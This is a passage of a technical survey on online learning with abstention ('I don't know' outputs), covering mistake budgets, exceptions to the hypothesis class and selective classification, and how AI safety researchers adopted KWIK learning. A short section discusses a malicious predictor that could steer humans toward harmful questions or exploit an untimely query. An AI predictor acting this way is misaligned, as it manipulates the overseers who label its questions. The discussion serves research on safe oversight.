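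The extended Littlestone dimension uses a version of Littlestone's trees in which every node has two solid edges, one for each label, and a dashed edge for only one of the labels. If the learner makes a prediction, the adversary declares it wrong and follows the solid edge for the other label. If the learner outputs ⊥, the adversary follows the dashed edge. So in every round the learner either makes a mistake or outputs ⊥. For k mistakes, the dimension is the largest m for which, in some such tree, every root-to-leaf path with at most k solid edges has length at least m.

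Zhang and Chaudhuri's example has four thresholds, which at the plant could be the rules "safe up to i cm", with i from 1 to 4. The tree starts with a 2 cm canister. The label "unsafe" would leave only the rule with i = 1 and end the game, while "safe" leads to a 3 cm canister and then to a 4 cm one. The dashed edges at 2 and 3 cm both lead to "safe", so a learner that may not make mistakes outputs ⊥ three times. Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider a learner that predicts "unsafe" at 2 cm, outputs ⊥ at 3 cm and predicts "safe" at 4 cm. The adversary contradicts both predictions, so after two mistakes and one ⊥ only the rule with i = 3 is left.

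If one mistake is allowed, the adversary needs a different tree. The learner could now predict "safe" at 2 cm, and contradicting it would end the game after one round. The adversary does better by starting with the 3 cm canister, because the rules split two against two and another round with a mistake or an "I don't know" always follows. So the dimension is 3 for k = 0 and 2 for k = 1.

For a finite class it can be calculated recursively. Let V₀ and V₁ again be what remains of the version space V after each label. For k ≥ 1,

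E(V, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min ( E(V_y, k), E(V_(1−y), k − 1) ),

where y is the label that the adversary reveals after ⊥, and E is zero when only one hypothesis is left. The minimum is there because the learner can choose between outputting ⊥ and risking a mistake by predicting y.

The optimal algorithm uses the same calculation. It acts like the enumeration algorithm if the surviving hypotheses agree or no mistakes are left. Otherwise it works out how many costly rounds could still follow each of its three possible outputs, and picks the output with the lowest number. (In the published pseudocode, the test for agreement is the wrong way round.)

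With the plant's 16 thresholds and one mistake allowed, suppose the first canister is 4 cm. Four rules label it unsafe and 12 label it safe. A wrong "safe" could lead to three more rounds with a mistake or ⊥, a wrong "unsafe" to 11, and ⊥ to four, so the algorithm predicts "safe". If the first canister is 8 cm instead, a wrong prediction either way could lead to seven more such rounds and ⊥ to only three, so the algorithm outputs ⊥. Mistakes and ⊥s never total more than five, compared with 15 when no mistakes are allowed. But the algorithm's choice doesn't depend on the consequences of a mistake, and a wrong "safe" at 4 cm bursts a canister.

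For thresholds, the dimension is the largest t that satisfies

1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no finite class can exceed this value, so thresholds are as hard as any class of their size. For a million hypotheses, the numbers are as follows:

| Permitted mistakes | Bound of Sayedi and colleagues on ⊥ outputs | Exact worst case for thresholds, mistakes and ⊥ together |
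|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 | 40 | 19 |

Allowing one mistake reduces the worst-case number of ⊥ outputs by almost a million, and allowing a second reduces it by about 1,200 more. By this measure, allowing the second is worthwhile only if a mistake is less than about 1,200 times as bad as a ⊥. An owner who thinks one burst canister is worse than a million stops of the belt should allow no mistakes.

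### A class with a few exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider targets outside H, as long as they differ from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. They call this the l-bias assumption. In the recycling plant example, the target "unsafe at 3 cm and from 10 cm up" differs from the 10 cm threshold only at 3 cm, so l = 1.

The size of l depends on what counts as an input. If the software receives only the length, all 3 cm cartridges are one exception, but if every photograph is a separate input, each of those cartridges is a new exception. Zhang and Chaudhuri use this to connect their problem to prediction with expert advice, where a learner combines the predictions of several experts. Adding the round number to each input makes all inputs distinct, and l-bias then means some expert makes at most l mistakes. Researchers had studied that assumption without ⊥ since the 1990s, and *Optimal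 Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) related the best possible number of mistakes to a version of Littlestone's dimension.

When up to l exceptions are allowed, a learner may have to make at least l mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove this with a class that contains a single hypothesis, "always safe", over infinitely many inputs. The adversary sends a new input each round. If the learner predicts "safe", the adversary declares the input unsafe, which uses up one exception. If the learner predicts "unsafe" or outputs ⊥, the adversary declares the input safe. If the learner guarantees at most k mistakes, where k is less than l, the adversary never runs out of exceptions and can continue forever. Every round is a mistake or a ⊥, and at most k are mistakes, so the number of ⊥ outputs has no limit.

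The theorem establishes only that such a class exists, but its proof works for any class over infinitely many inputs, and any hypothesis in the class can replace "always safe".

Random choices don't help either. Suppose l is 4 and the learner's expected number of mistakes must be at most 3. The adversary now declares an input unsafe only if the learner predicts "safe" with probability above 3/4. This happens at most three times, because a fourth would push the expected number of mistakes above 3. In every other round, the correct label is "safe" and the learner outputs "unsafe" or ⊥ with probability at least 1/4. Each "unsafe" is a mistake, so its probabilities over all these rounds can add up to at most 3. The rest must go to ⊥, so the expected number of ⊥ outputs grows without limit.

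For some infinite classes, the learner must make even more mistakes. Let H contain every rule that labels all but at most d inputs safe. Its Littlestone dimension is d, so a learner can keep to at most d mistakes if the true concept is in H. With l-bias, there can be l + d unsafe inputs. The learner can't tell the d inputs that a hypothesis labels unsafe from the l that it mislabels, and the same adversary forces at least l + d mistakes unless the learner may output ⊥ without limit.

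A finite class never needs this extra allowance. Zhang and Chaudhuri run their optimal algorithm on the enlarged class H^l, which contains every function that differs from a member of H on at most l inputs. If k is at least l, the number of mistakes and ⊥ outputs together is at most

e (k + 1) |H|^(1/(k+1−l)),

where e is about 2.718. For a million hypotheses and one exception, this is about 5.4 million for one permitted mistake, 8,200 for two and 1,100 for three. In effect, l of the mistakes pay for the exceptions, and only the rest reduce the number of ⊥ outputs. For the 16 thresholds the bound is useless, since memorization needs at most 15 labels.

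For infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, the corresponding bound is

(k + 1) e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−d)),

provided that k is at least l + d. With d = 3 and l = 2, it falls from about 977,000 for five permitted mistakes to about 810 for eight.

The change at k = l can be abrupt. In the earlier example of a trusted rule with one possible exception among 10-by-10-pixel images, a learner that must avoid every mistake may output ⊥ about 10^30 times. If one mistake is allowed, the learner follows the rule, remembers the exception when it finds it, and never outputs ⊥.

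### Why the learner has to see every label

In that example, the learner can remember the exception only because it sees the correct label after its mistake. A KWIK learner doesn't see that label, so it would repeat the error whenever the same image came up.

A short original argument shows that this holds more generally. Suppose a deterministic learner gets labels only after ⊥ but may make k mistakes. When surviving hypotheses disagree on an input, the adversary sends that input up to 2k + 1 times in a row. If the learner never output ⊥, it would predict one of the two labels at least k + 1 times, and it would make more than k mistakes if the target were a surviving hypothesis that assigns the other label. The learner must therefore output ⊥ during these repeats, and the adversary can then reveal whichever label forces more ⊥s later. In the worst case, the learner outputs ⊥ as often as if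 it were allowed no mistakes, which is 999,999 times for a million thresholds. With l-bias and infinitely many inputs, the number of ⊥s has no finite limit, however large k is.

Whether the true labels are available after predictions depends on the application. The owner of the bar finds out every evening whether there was a fight. At the plant, workers may discover that a canister was wrongly labeled "safe" when it bursts, but if they discard every canister labeled "unsafe" without opening it, they don't discover the false alarms.

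In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) studied learners that see labels only after abstaining, without assuming realizability. The classifiers in their class may also abstain, and they compared the learner with the one that abstains least among those that make no errors. For any μ above 0 and up to 1, their method makes at most T^μ mistakes in T rounds and abstains at most about T^(1−μ) more times than that classifier. With a million rounds and μ = 1/2, both bounds are about 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. They proved that this dependence on T is the best possible.

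A teacher can also supply the missing information. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison extended the mistake budget to noisy labels and applied it to an agent that learns partly from demonstrations. An agent might need 2^n attempts to open a combination lock with n binary settings, but a teacher can show it the combination in one demonstration. Their agent explores wherever its learner outputs ⊥ and trusts the predictions elsewhere. Before each attempt it reports how much reward it expects, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if this is well below what the teacher could achieve. The number of demonstrations therefore depends only on mistakes that make a policy look worse than it is. An agent that overestimates its reward has to discover this from its own experience, which is fine in their simulated world of blocks but would not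 be at the plant.

### When l is unknown or keeps growing

The l-bias assumption is still a form of realizability, because it requires the target to be in H^l. If even the best hypothesis in the class is wrong on half of all inputs, the assumption holds only if l is about half the number of inputs. The learner must then be allowed at least that many mistakes, or it may have to memorize most of the labels.

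If the designers set l too low, the learner can at least discover this, since it sees every label. At some point no function in H^l fits the labels, so the version space is empty. With two possible labels, this happens only when all the surviving functions predict the same wrong label, so the learner always makes a confident error before it discovers the problem.

Designers who don't know l could start with a guess of 1 and restart the learner with twice the guess whenever the version space is empty. If l is really 10 and they always allow two more mistakes than the current guess, they allow 3, 4, 6, 10 and 18 mistakes for guesses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One further error reveals each of the four wrong guesses, so the learner makes at most 45 mistakes, compared with 12 if the designers had known l. This method works for any finite l, but the designers can't calculate the limit in advance, because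 no finite record can rule out more exceptions.

The exceptions may also never stop. If every photograph is a separate input and the best rule mislabels one in 1,000, the plant gets two exceptions a day, or 730 a year. Eventually l exceeds any fixed budget, and an adversary can then force the learner to output ⊥ on every new photograph. The designers could raise the budget by 730 mistakes a year, but then the learner may be wrong as often as the best rule in the class, which is roughly what agnostic learning already allowed in the 1990s.

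## How AI safety agendas took up KWIK, 2014 to 2016

While learning theorists were working out how many fewer ⊥ outputs a learner needs for each mistake it is allowed, some AI safety researchers became interested in KWIK learning because it allows no mistakes. Several of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to ensure that AI systems far more capable than humans do what their operators intend.

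### Questions that the training data leave open

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, thought it implausible that anyone could write down the operators' intentions in full, so a machine would have to learn them from labeled examples. If the operators label many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of needless suffering "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. A capable system acting on this rule might build large numbers of simple animatronic figures that mimic happiness. The training examples would not contradict the rule if they included no such figures.

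Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that would find the dimensions on which its training data give no information and ask the operators about them. The system might produce a scene that resembles the earlier examples except that the smiling figures aren't human. They listed this as an open problem, and Taylor and colleagues later discussed it as inductive ambiguity identification.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) describes a hypothetical system that asks about gaps in its data, most of which don't matter. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and it asks whether the happy figures need brains only after the programmers have lost interest. A KWIK learner avoids part of this problem because it asks only about inputs it receives. But if its hypothesis class includes rules in which the wind matters, it may still have to ask whenever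 the wind changes.

Soares also explains why a wrong rule that works on everyday scenes could fail badly in use. An optimizing system looks for the outcome its rule rates highest, and it may push any feature the rule ignores to an extreme. For example, almost all the happy human-shaped things in human experience are about two metres tall and have moral worth, but the way to get the largest number of them is to make tiny ones that have no moral worth. The system's search therefore produces inputs on which the rule is wrong, much as an adversary would, and a guarantee that assumes independent random examples doesn't cover them.

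### The tank parable

Soares illustrates the problem with an old story about tanks, and so do Taylor and colleagues. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the US army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well that the researchers became suspicious. They found that the network had learned to measure brightness, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one.

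The story is best treated as a parable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which differ on what the network was supposed to detect and what it detected instead. None of them leads to a primary source. The story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. But classifiers do make this kind of error. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his lab that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The lab had made the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides.

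Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognize that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask.

### Why KWIK looked promising

In their agenda, Taylor and colleagues seek guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They considered several existing methods and found that most could not provide such guarantees.

A Bayesian classifier could become uncertain about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day if it had a variable for how much the light level matters. But somebody has to give it the right variables, which is difficult in practice.

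In active learning, the learner chooses examples for a human to label. It could pick a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, and the label would rule out brightness as the distinguishing feature. However, active learning's guarantees usually require either a very simple hypothesis class or test examples drawn independently from a distribution the learner can already sample during training. Taylor and colleagues point out that the Soviets might disguise their tanks as American ones once they learned about the classifier, so the test pictures would no longer resemble the training pictures.

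Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. For an ambiguous picture, the set would usually contain both labels. The method assumes that examples are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, which is only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws. A 5% failure rate would also mean 100 failures a day at the recycling plant, and it is far too high where a single error could be very harmful.

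A KWIK learner accepts inputs in any order, makes only finitely many queries and, when KWIK's conditions hold, makes no critical errors. If one hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank and another is that the user cares about brightness, the two disagree on a bright picture of an American tank. The learner then outputs ⊥, and a human supplies the label.

*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* also favors KWIK learning because the questions themselves can be dangerous. An active learner looks for questions on which its predictors disagree. If one predictor is malicious, it could disagree about a strange question that does harm when a human has to answer it. A KWIK learner passes on only questions that came up anyway, so a malicious predictor can't invent a harmful question, though it can wait for one to come up. However, the learner may have to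 stop and ask at a bad moment. The post suggests searching ahead for likely disagreements, using a search too weak to find questions that a predictor has optimized to do harm.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, explains in *Active learning for opaque predictors* how a malicious predictor could arise. A very powerful predictor might give significant weight to the possibility that its observations come from a simulation, and whoever controls the simulation might want to mislead it. He calls this class of errors exotic, but thinks worst-case guarantees are worth pursuing anyway.

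Taylor and colleagues didn't think KWIK learning was ready for use in highly capable systems. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few dimensions. The guarantees needed a hypothesis whose probabilities were always well calibrated, which they called a strong realizability assumption. Agnostic KWIK learning relaxed this assumption but required exponentially many labels. They wrote that a learner would ideally detect patterns that none of its hypotheses can model and flag the predictions that might be wrong. The enumeration algorithm can't do this with two labels and no noise.

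### A concept that is neither type nor brightness

Taylor and colleagues end their example with the learner's query about the bright American tank, but the example can be extended. Suppose the army wants to know which side a tank is fighting for. Each side repaints the tanks it captures, so a tank's markings show its side. The training pictures show only Soviet-built tanks with Soviet markings on sunny days, all labeled "enemy", and American-built tanks with American markings on cloudy days, all labeled "friendly".

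The learner has the same two hypotheses as before. The type rule labels Soviet-built tanks "enemy", and the brightness rule labels sunny pictures "enemy". Both fit the training data, but the intended concept isn't in the class. Two new pictures then arrive:

| Picture | Type rule | Brightness rule | Output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-built, American markings, sunny | Friendly | Enemy | ⊥ | Friendly |
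| Soviet-built, American markings, cloudy | Enemy | Already removed | Enemy | Friendly |

For the first picture, the learner asks the question that Taylor and colleagues hoped it would ask. The answer rules out the brightness rule, and the learner then labels a captured tank "enemy" without asking. The army may fire on its own soldiers, and the learner will repeat the error with the next captured tank.

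If the two pictures arrive in the opposite order, the result is arguably worse. The rules disagree about the captured tank, so the learner outputs ⊥. The answer is "friendly", which eliminates the type rule and leaves only the brightness rule. The learner then labels every American tank in sunshine "enemy". If the captured tank appears on a sunny day instead, both rules label it "enemy", so the learner mislabels it before ever outputting ⊥.

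A third hypothesis about markings would prevent all of these errors, and the learner would then ask at most two questions, but someone has to think of that hypothesis first. Soares worries that people who assemble training data will leave out distinctions that seem too obvious to mention, and they could easily leave the same distinctions out of the hypothesis class.

### A good predictor in place of the true one

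Some of the safety literature uses a weaker condition than realizability. *Reliable prediction*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, requires one hypothesis to be "good (efficient relative to the learner)". Roughly, this means the learner can't systematically foresee the hypothesis's errors. The learner's predictions must then be within ε of a good prediction, whereas the original KWIK framework requires them to be within ε of the truth.

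The page gives the example of 100 experts, each of which states a probability for how a human would answer a question. If the predictions of all the experts that have done well so far are within ε of one another, the learner outputs one of them. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, sees the human's answer, and adjusts the experts' scores.

This helps in some cases. Suppose one in ten Soviet-built tanks is captured and none of the experts can read markings. An expert that gives every Soviet-built tank a 0.9 probability of being an enemy is efficient relative to a learner that can't read markings either. If the remaining experts agree with it, the learner outputs 0.9, which matches the actual frequency. An army that fires only when the probability is above 0.99 would then look more closely, whereas the learner in the table simply labeled the tank "enemy".

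However, the learner also outputs 0.9 for a tank with an American star painted on its side. This prediction is badly wrong, but it satisfies the guarantee because it matches a good expert's prediction. If the proportion of captured tanks rises to half, 0.9 also becomes too high for Soviet-built tanks in general, but the learner won't detect the error as long as the experts agree.

An expert that is best on average wouldn't be enough, because the learner scores experts only on questions where they disagree. The type rule may be right far more often than the brightness rule, but a single cloudy picture of a captured tank eliminated it.

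Christiano uses a different condition in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* (2016). He imagines a system that predicts a human's answers to 100,000 questions a day, while the human has time to answer only one. The day goes badly if any prediction is unacceptable. He assumes that some predictor, GoodEnough, always makes acceptable predictions, though it need not predict the human perfectly. The system uses another predictor, Predict, which does almost as well as GoodEnough on any sequence of questions.

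He measures this by log loss. A predictor that gives probability p to the correct answer loses log₂(1/p) bits, so it loses one bit at a probability of 1/2 and ten bits at 1/1,024. Predict's total loss never exceeds GoodEnough's by more than 10 bits. If Predict's expected loss over a day's questions is within one bit of GoodEnough's, the day goes well.

On a bad day, Predict is at least one bit worse than GoodEnough over 100,000 questions, or 1/100,000 of a bit per question on average. If the human answers one question at random, each bad day uses up an expected 1/100,000 of a bit out of the 10 bits, so there could be a million bad days, or about 2,700 years.

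The number of bad days depends heavily on which questions the human answers. If Predict keeps an explicit distribution over hypotheses, with at least a thousandth of the probability on hypotheses as good as GoodEnough, then having the human answer the most contentious question each day limits the number of bad days to 1,000. Christiano doubts that any method can do much better in the worst case, where there are about 1,000 equally likely models and each makes one odd prediction of its own.

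However, a powerful predictor may not contain a readable list of hypotheses. If it gives "yes" a probability of 50%, its implicit hypotheses may be evenly split between "yes" and "no", or the human may really be equally likely to give either answer. Asking the human helps only in the first case. Whether asking is useful depends on the gap between Predict and GoodEnough, and Christiano saw no clear way to estimate that gap from Predict's output.

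Neither condition solves the problem of the captured tank. Arbital's condition can hold even when every expert ignores markings, but its guarantee then allows the error. Christiano's guarantee would rule out the error, but only if some predictor handles captured tanks acceptably, and neither of the two rules in the example does. His condition does relax realizability, because the predictor can have harmless imperfections.

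In his forum post, Christiano describes two problems. Some bad predictions persist because the system rarely gets feedback on them, and a small number of errors have catastrophic consequences. He considers the first problem more important. The error about captured tanks also persists because feedback is rare, but feedback alone wouldn't correct it, because the learner has no better hypothesis to adopt.

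### A grain of truth

Taylor and colleagues also suggest doing without a list of hypotheses. The learner would instead have one joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions, which specifies how each answer changes the probabilities of the others. In the tank example, it might at first give a Soviet-built tank on a cloudy day a 50% chance of being an enemy. It would represent the ambiguity as a correlation between this answer and the answer for an American-built tank on a sunny day, so learning that the American-built tank is friendly would raise the chance to nearly 100%.

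They thought useful guarantees might be possible if the joint distribution contained a "grain of truth", meaning it was a mixture of a good distribution and some others. They gave no theorem, but a short calculation shows what a grain of truth can guarantee in the simplest case.

Suppose the mixture M gives weight w to a component Q that assigns probability 1 to the correct answer to every question. The learner updates M on each answer it receives. It outputs an answer only if M gives that answer a probability above 1 − w, and otherwise outputs ⊥.

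1. No observed answer ever contradicts Q, so its weight never falls below w. If some answer is wrong, Q puts its whole weight on a different one, which leaves a probability of at most 1 − w for the wrong answer. The learner therefore never outputs it.
2. Whenever the learner outputs ⊥, M gave the correct answer a probability of at most 1 − w. After n such rounds, the probability that M originally gave to all n answers together is at most (1 − w)^n. It is also at least w, because Q alone contributes that much.

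So (1 − w)^n ≥ w, which gives

n ≤ ln(1/w) / (−ln(1 − w)).

For w = 1/1,024, the learner outputs ⊥ at most 7,094 times and never makes an error. It needs only w and the probabilities that M assigns, so M can be a black box. This is an advantage over the enumeration algorithm, which has to check every hypothesis.

The method still assumes realizability, because it requires Q to have positive weight in the mixture. If the mixture contains only the type and brightness rules, then after the first question it gives a 100% probability that the captured tank is an enemy. A broader mixture is more likely to contain Q but usually gives it less weight. Christiano suggests Solomonoff induction as one model for Predict. This idealized method mixes all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If Q takes 100 bits to describe, its weight is roughly 2^(−100), and the limit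 on ⊥ outputs is about 9 × 10^31.

Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, and Taylor and colleagues note that reasoning with a full joint distribution would be intractable. A practical system would have to use an approximation, which might not preserve the grain of truth.

The assumption that Q is certain also matters. If a human would answer "yes" to some type of question 70% of the time, a good component gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. M's probability then never rises above 1 − w, and the learner keeps asking about questions of that type indefinitely. To stop, it would have to detect that the remaining uncertainty comes from the human, which is the difficulty Christiano had described.

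### Unanimous prediction

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes an early working system of this kind, which translates questions about geography into database queries. The system learns from a fixed set of examples and outputs either a translation or "don't know". It is closer to Rivest and Sloan's reliable learning than to KWIK learning, because it has no limit on how often it may abstain and gets no label when it does.

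The system treats a question as a collection of words and a query as a collection of symbols. It assumes that each word always contributes the same symbols, possibly none. A mapping specifies what every word contributes. The system answers a question only if all mappings that fit the training examples give the same output.

For example, suppose the training data contain translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". To translate "area of Ohio", the system can start with the symbols for "cities in Ohio", subtract those for "cities in Iowa", and add those for "area of Iowa". It doesn't have to determine which word produced which symbol. The KWIK learner for noise-free linear regression uses the same test.

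There can be infinitely many consistent mappings if the contributions may be fractions, but Khani and colleagues proved that checking two is enough. They find one mapping and choose the second at random from a small ball of consistent mappings around it. If some pair of consistent mappings disagrees on an input, the two chosen ones disagree on it with probability 1. Suppose the only training example is "area of", which translates to the single symbol AREA. One mapping might assign 0.3 of the symbol to "area" and 0.7 to "of", while the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. They agree on "area of" but not on "area" alone, so the system outputs "don't know" for "area".

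Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer the system gave was correct (100% precision). It recovered the right symbols for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of these, there was only one compatible way to combine the symbols into a full query, so the system produced complete queries for 59% of the test set. The best conventional system at the time had a precision and recall of 91.1%, but it didn't guarantee any individual answer. Khani and colleagues suggest running such a system alongside theirs, so that theirs could certify 59% of the answers, or sending the questions their system abstains on to humans.

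The proof of perfect precision assumes that the true mapping is in the class, which Khani and colleagues acknowledge is false for real language. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the test result, which comes from a fairly small sample. With no errors in about 165 complete queries, the true error rate could be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence, even if future questions resemble the test questions.

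A hypothesis class that doesn't contain the true mapping can cause errors. In GeoQuery, "largest" means "biggest" before "city" but "longest" before "river". Suppose a system that treats single words as its units has seen "largest city", "city" and "river". It can compute "largest river" by subtracting "city" from "largest city" and adding "river". All consistent mappings agree on the result, which is a query for the biggest river instead of the longest. Khani and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of adjacent words as units. They also found that allowing negative contributions made the model fit GeoQuery better. One symbol occurs in every query unless the question contains a proper noun, so a proper noun has to subtract it.

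Noise in the training data doesn't necessarily break the guarantee. If an adversary has added or deleted at most a known number of symbols, the system can keep every mapping whose outputs differ from the training outputs by no more than that number. The true mapping then remains in the set, so precision stays at 100%, but the system answers fewer questions. For example, if one symbol may be wrong, the system can no longer fully rely on a word it has seen in only one example.

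This works only if contributions are whole numbers. With fractions, tiny changes to a mapping always stay within the allowance, so the mappings never agree exactly and the system never answers. For GeoQuery, Khani and colleagues instead found the mapping with the smallest total error and deleted every training example that it didn't fit exactly. Those examples are probably noisy if the hypothesis class contains the true mapping, but otherwise they may be the evidence that it doesn't. For example, a system with single-word units that had also seen "largest river" could not fit all four examples. It might delete "largest river" and would then be confident in the wrong translation.

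### Ambiguous training data after 2016

From 2019, several researchers studied agents that ask a mentor when they are unsure. These agents make queries, as in KWIK learning, but have a different guarantee. Others kept working on the ambiguity. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong describes training images in which every smiling person has "happy" written across the picture and everyone else has "sad". A classifier could learn to classify by the word and ignore the face. A smiling person labeled "sad" would separate the two concepts, just as the American tank in sunshine separates tank type from brightness.

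Armstrong also argues that a goal that keeps its original, naive definition can go badly wrong as a system becomes more capable and its model of the world changes, and that goals should change along with the model. A KWIK learner's hypothesis class, however, is fixed at the start. If the army's software later learned to recognize markings for some other purpose, its classifier would still have only the type rule, and nothing in the KWIK protocol would make it request labels for captured tanks.

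## Abstention guarantees that need no correct hypothesis, 2010 to 2026

If a learner may ask only a limited number of questions and the target can be anything, some of its answers will be wrong. Researchers who wanted guarantees without a correct hypothesis therefore had to accept some errors. Most worked outside the KWIK framework and either assumed something about where the inputs come from or compared the learner with the best available hypothesis. Work on adversarial inputs mostly kept the realizability assumption. The calculations for the recycling plant are again original illustrations.

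### Selective classification

In selective classification, a learner trains on random labeled examples, then labels new inputs from the same distribution or abstains, without receiving any more labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener began in 2010 with an error-free version, which Balsubramani describes in his survey. The classifier answers only if all hypotheses that fit the training examples agree on the label, as in Rivest and Sloan's reliable learning. This guarantees that every answer is correct, but it still requires realizability.

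El-Yaniv and Wiener also limited how often the classifier abstains. The surviving hypotheses agree on every training example, so none of the m examples can lie in the region where they disagree. If a region has a probability above ε, all m examples miss it with probability at most e^(−εm). With 15 canister lengths there are at most 2^15 possible regions, so with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier abstains on at most a fraction

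ε = (1/m) (15 ln 2 + ln (1/δ))

of new canisters. For 2,000 labeled canisters and 95% confidence, this is 0.67%, or about 13 canisters a day.

No other classifier that is guaranteed to make no errors can abstain less. Any answer it gave where two surviving hypotheses disagree would contradict at least one of them, and that one could be the target.

### Matching the best hypothesis, including its mistakes

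In 2011 Wiener and El-Yaniv dropped realizability. Their new classifier keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the training examples is close to the lowest in the class, and answers only if all of these agree. The permitted gap is

4 √( 2 (d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m ),

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its hypotheses can assign every combination of labels. For thresholds d is 1, because no threshold labels a shorter canister unsafe and a longer one safe.

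With high probability, the hypotheses the classifier keeps include the best one in the class, so whenever the classifier answers, it agrees with that best hypothesis. El-Yaniv and Wiener later called such a classifier pointwise-competitive, according to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025). The guarantee assumes random training examples instead of realizability, but an answer is still wrong whenever the best hypothesis is wrong on that input.

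Suppose again that 4% of the plant's canisters are 3 cm cartridges and that the best threshold, 10 cm, is wrong only about these. The other 14 lengths are equally common, so moving the threshold to 9 or 11 cm adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate. For 95% confidence, the classifier would typically do the following:

| Labeled canisters | Permitted gap in error rate | Thresholds it keeps | Lengths on which it abstains |
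|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48 points | 2 to 16 cm | 2 to 15 cm |
| 100,000 | 7.6 points | 9 to 11 cm | 9 and 10 cm |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 points | 10 cm | None |

The classifier meets its guarantee throughout. After 2,000 labels, it abstains on the cartridges. After 100,000, it classifies them as safe and abstains only at 9 and 10 cm, where the best threshold is right. After a million, it never abstains and sends all 80 cartridges a day to the crusher, although its training data include about 40,000 correctly labeled cartridges.

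More data makes it clearer which threshold is best, but the method doesn't check whether that threshold is right at 3 cm. A designer could look for lengths that the best threshold usually misclassifies. This is easy with 15 lengths and much harder with photographs, where almost every input is new.

### Reliable agnostic learning

A different benchmark avoids this failure. Long's _On Agnostic Learning with {0, *, 1}-Valued and Real-Valued Hypotheses_ (2001) compared a learner with hypotheses that may themselves say "don't know", and characterized the classes that are learnable in this sense. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour introduced reliable agnostic learning in 2009, which compares the learner only with hypotheses that never make the more serious kind of error.

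At the plant, the worse error is calling a dangerous canister safe. Only the thresholds from 1 to 3 cm always avoid it, and the best of them is 3 cm, which wrongly rejects every canister from 4 to 9 cm. A reliable learner may call dangerous canisters safe at a rate of at most ε, and its false alarm rate may exceed that of the 3 cm threshold by at most ε.

A fully reliable learner limits both kinds of error and abstains where it can't. For thresholds, it can choose two rules from the training data:

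1. The highest threshold that calls no dangerous training canister safe. With enough data this is 3 cm.
2. The lowest threshold that calls no safe training canister unsafe. With enough data this is 10 cm.

It answers where the two agree and abstains elsewhere. The result differs from that of the agnostic selective classifier with a million labels:

| Length | Share of canisters | Correct label | Agnostic selective classifier | Fully reliable classifier |
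|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 cm | 14% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 cm | 4% | Unsafe | Safe | ⊥ |
| 4 to 9 cm | 41% | Safe | Safe | ⊥ |
| 10 to 15 cm | 41% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The proof needs only the calculation for PAC learning. With 738 random canisters, there is at most a 1% chance that any of the 16 thresholds wrongly calls more than 1% of all canisters safe but makes no such mistake in the sample. The same holds for false alarms. So with probability at least 98%, the learner gives wrong answers on at most 2% of canisters, whatever the target is. The proof doesn't need realizability because some threshold always passes each test. The 1 cm threshold calls nothing safe, and the 16 cm threshold calls nothing unsafe.

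This is the most useful guarantee so far for a class that may be wrong, but it requires many abstentions. The classifier abstains on 45% of canisters, or about 900 a day, and at a minute per stop the belt is stopped for 15 hours a day. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that any single answer is correct. If only one canister in 100,000 is a cartridge, 738 examples will almost certainly include none, and the learner may then call cartridges safe.

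### A price for abstaining

Selective classification and reliable agnostic learning both assume that training examples and later inputs come from the same distribution. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, also gave a guarantee for arbitrary sequences. In their setting, the learner incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed loss c, between 0 and 1, for abstaining.

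The learner chooses among K experts, each with a rule for predicting and a rule for abstaining. It sees the correct label only if it makes a prediction, the reverse of KWIK learning. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that says it doesn't understand, and so gets no feedback on whether its answer would have been right. When the learner abstains, it observes only the loss of the experts that also abstained.

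Their algorithm picks experts at random and gradually favours those with low estimated costs. Over T rounds, its expected total cost exceeds that of the best expert by at most

√( 2 (c² + 1) T ln K ).

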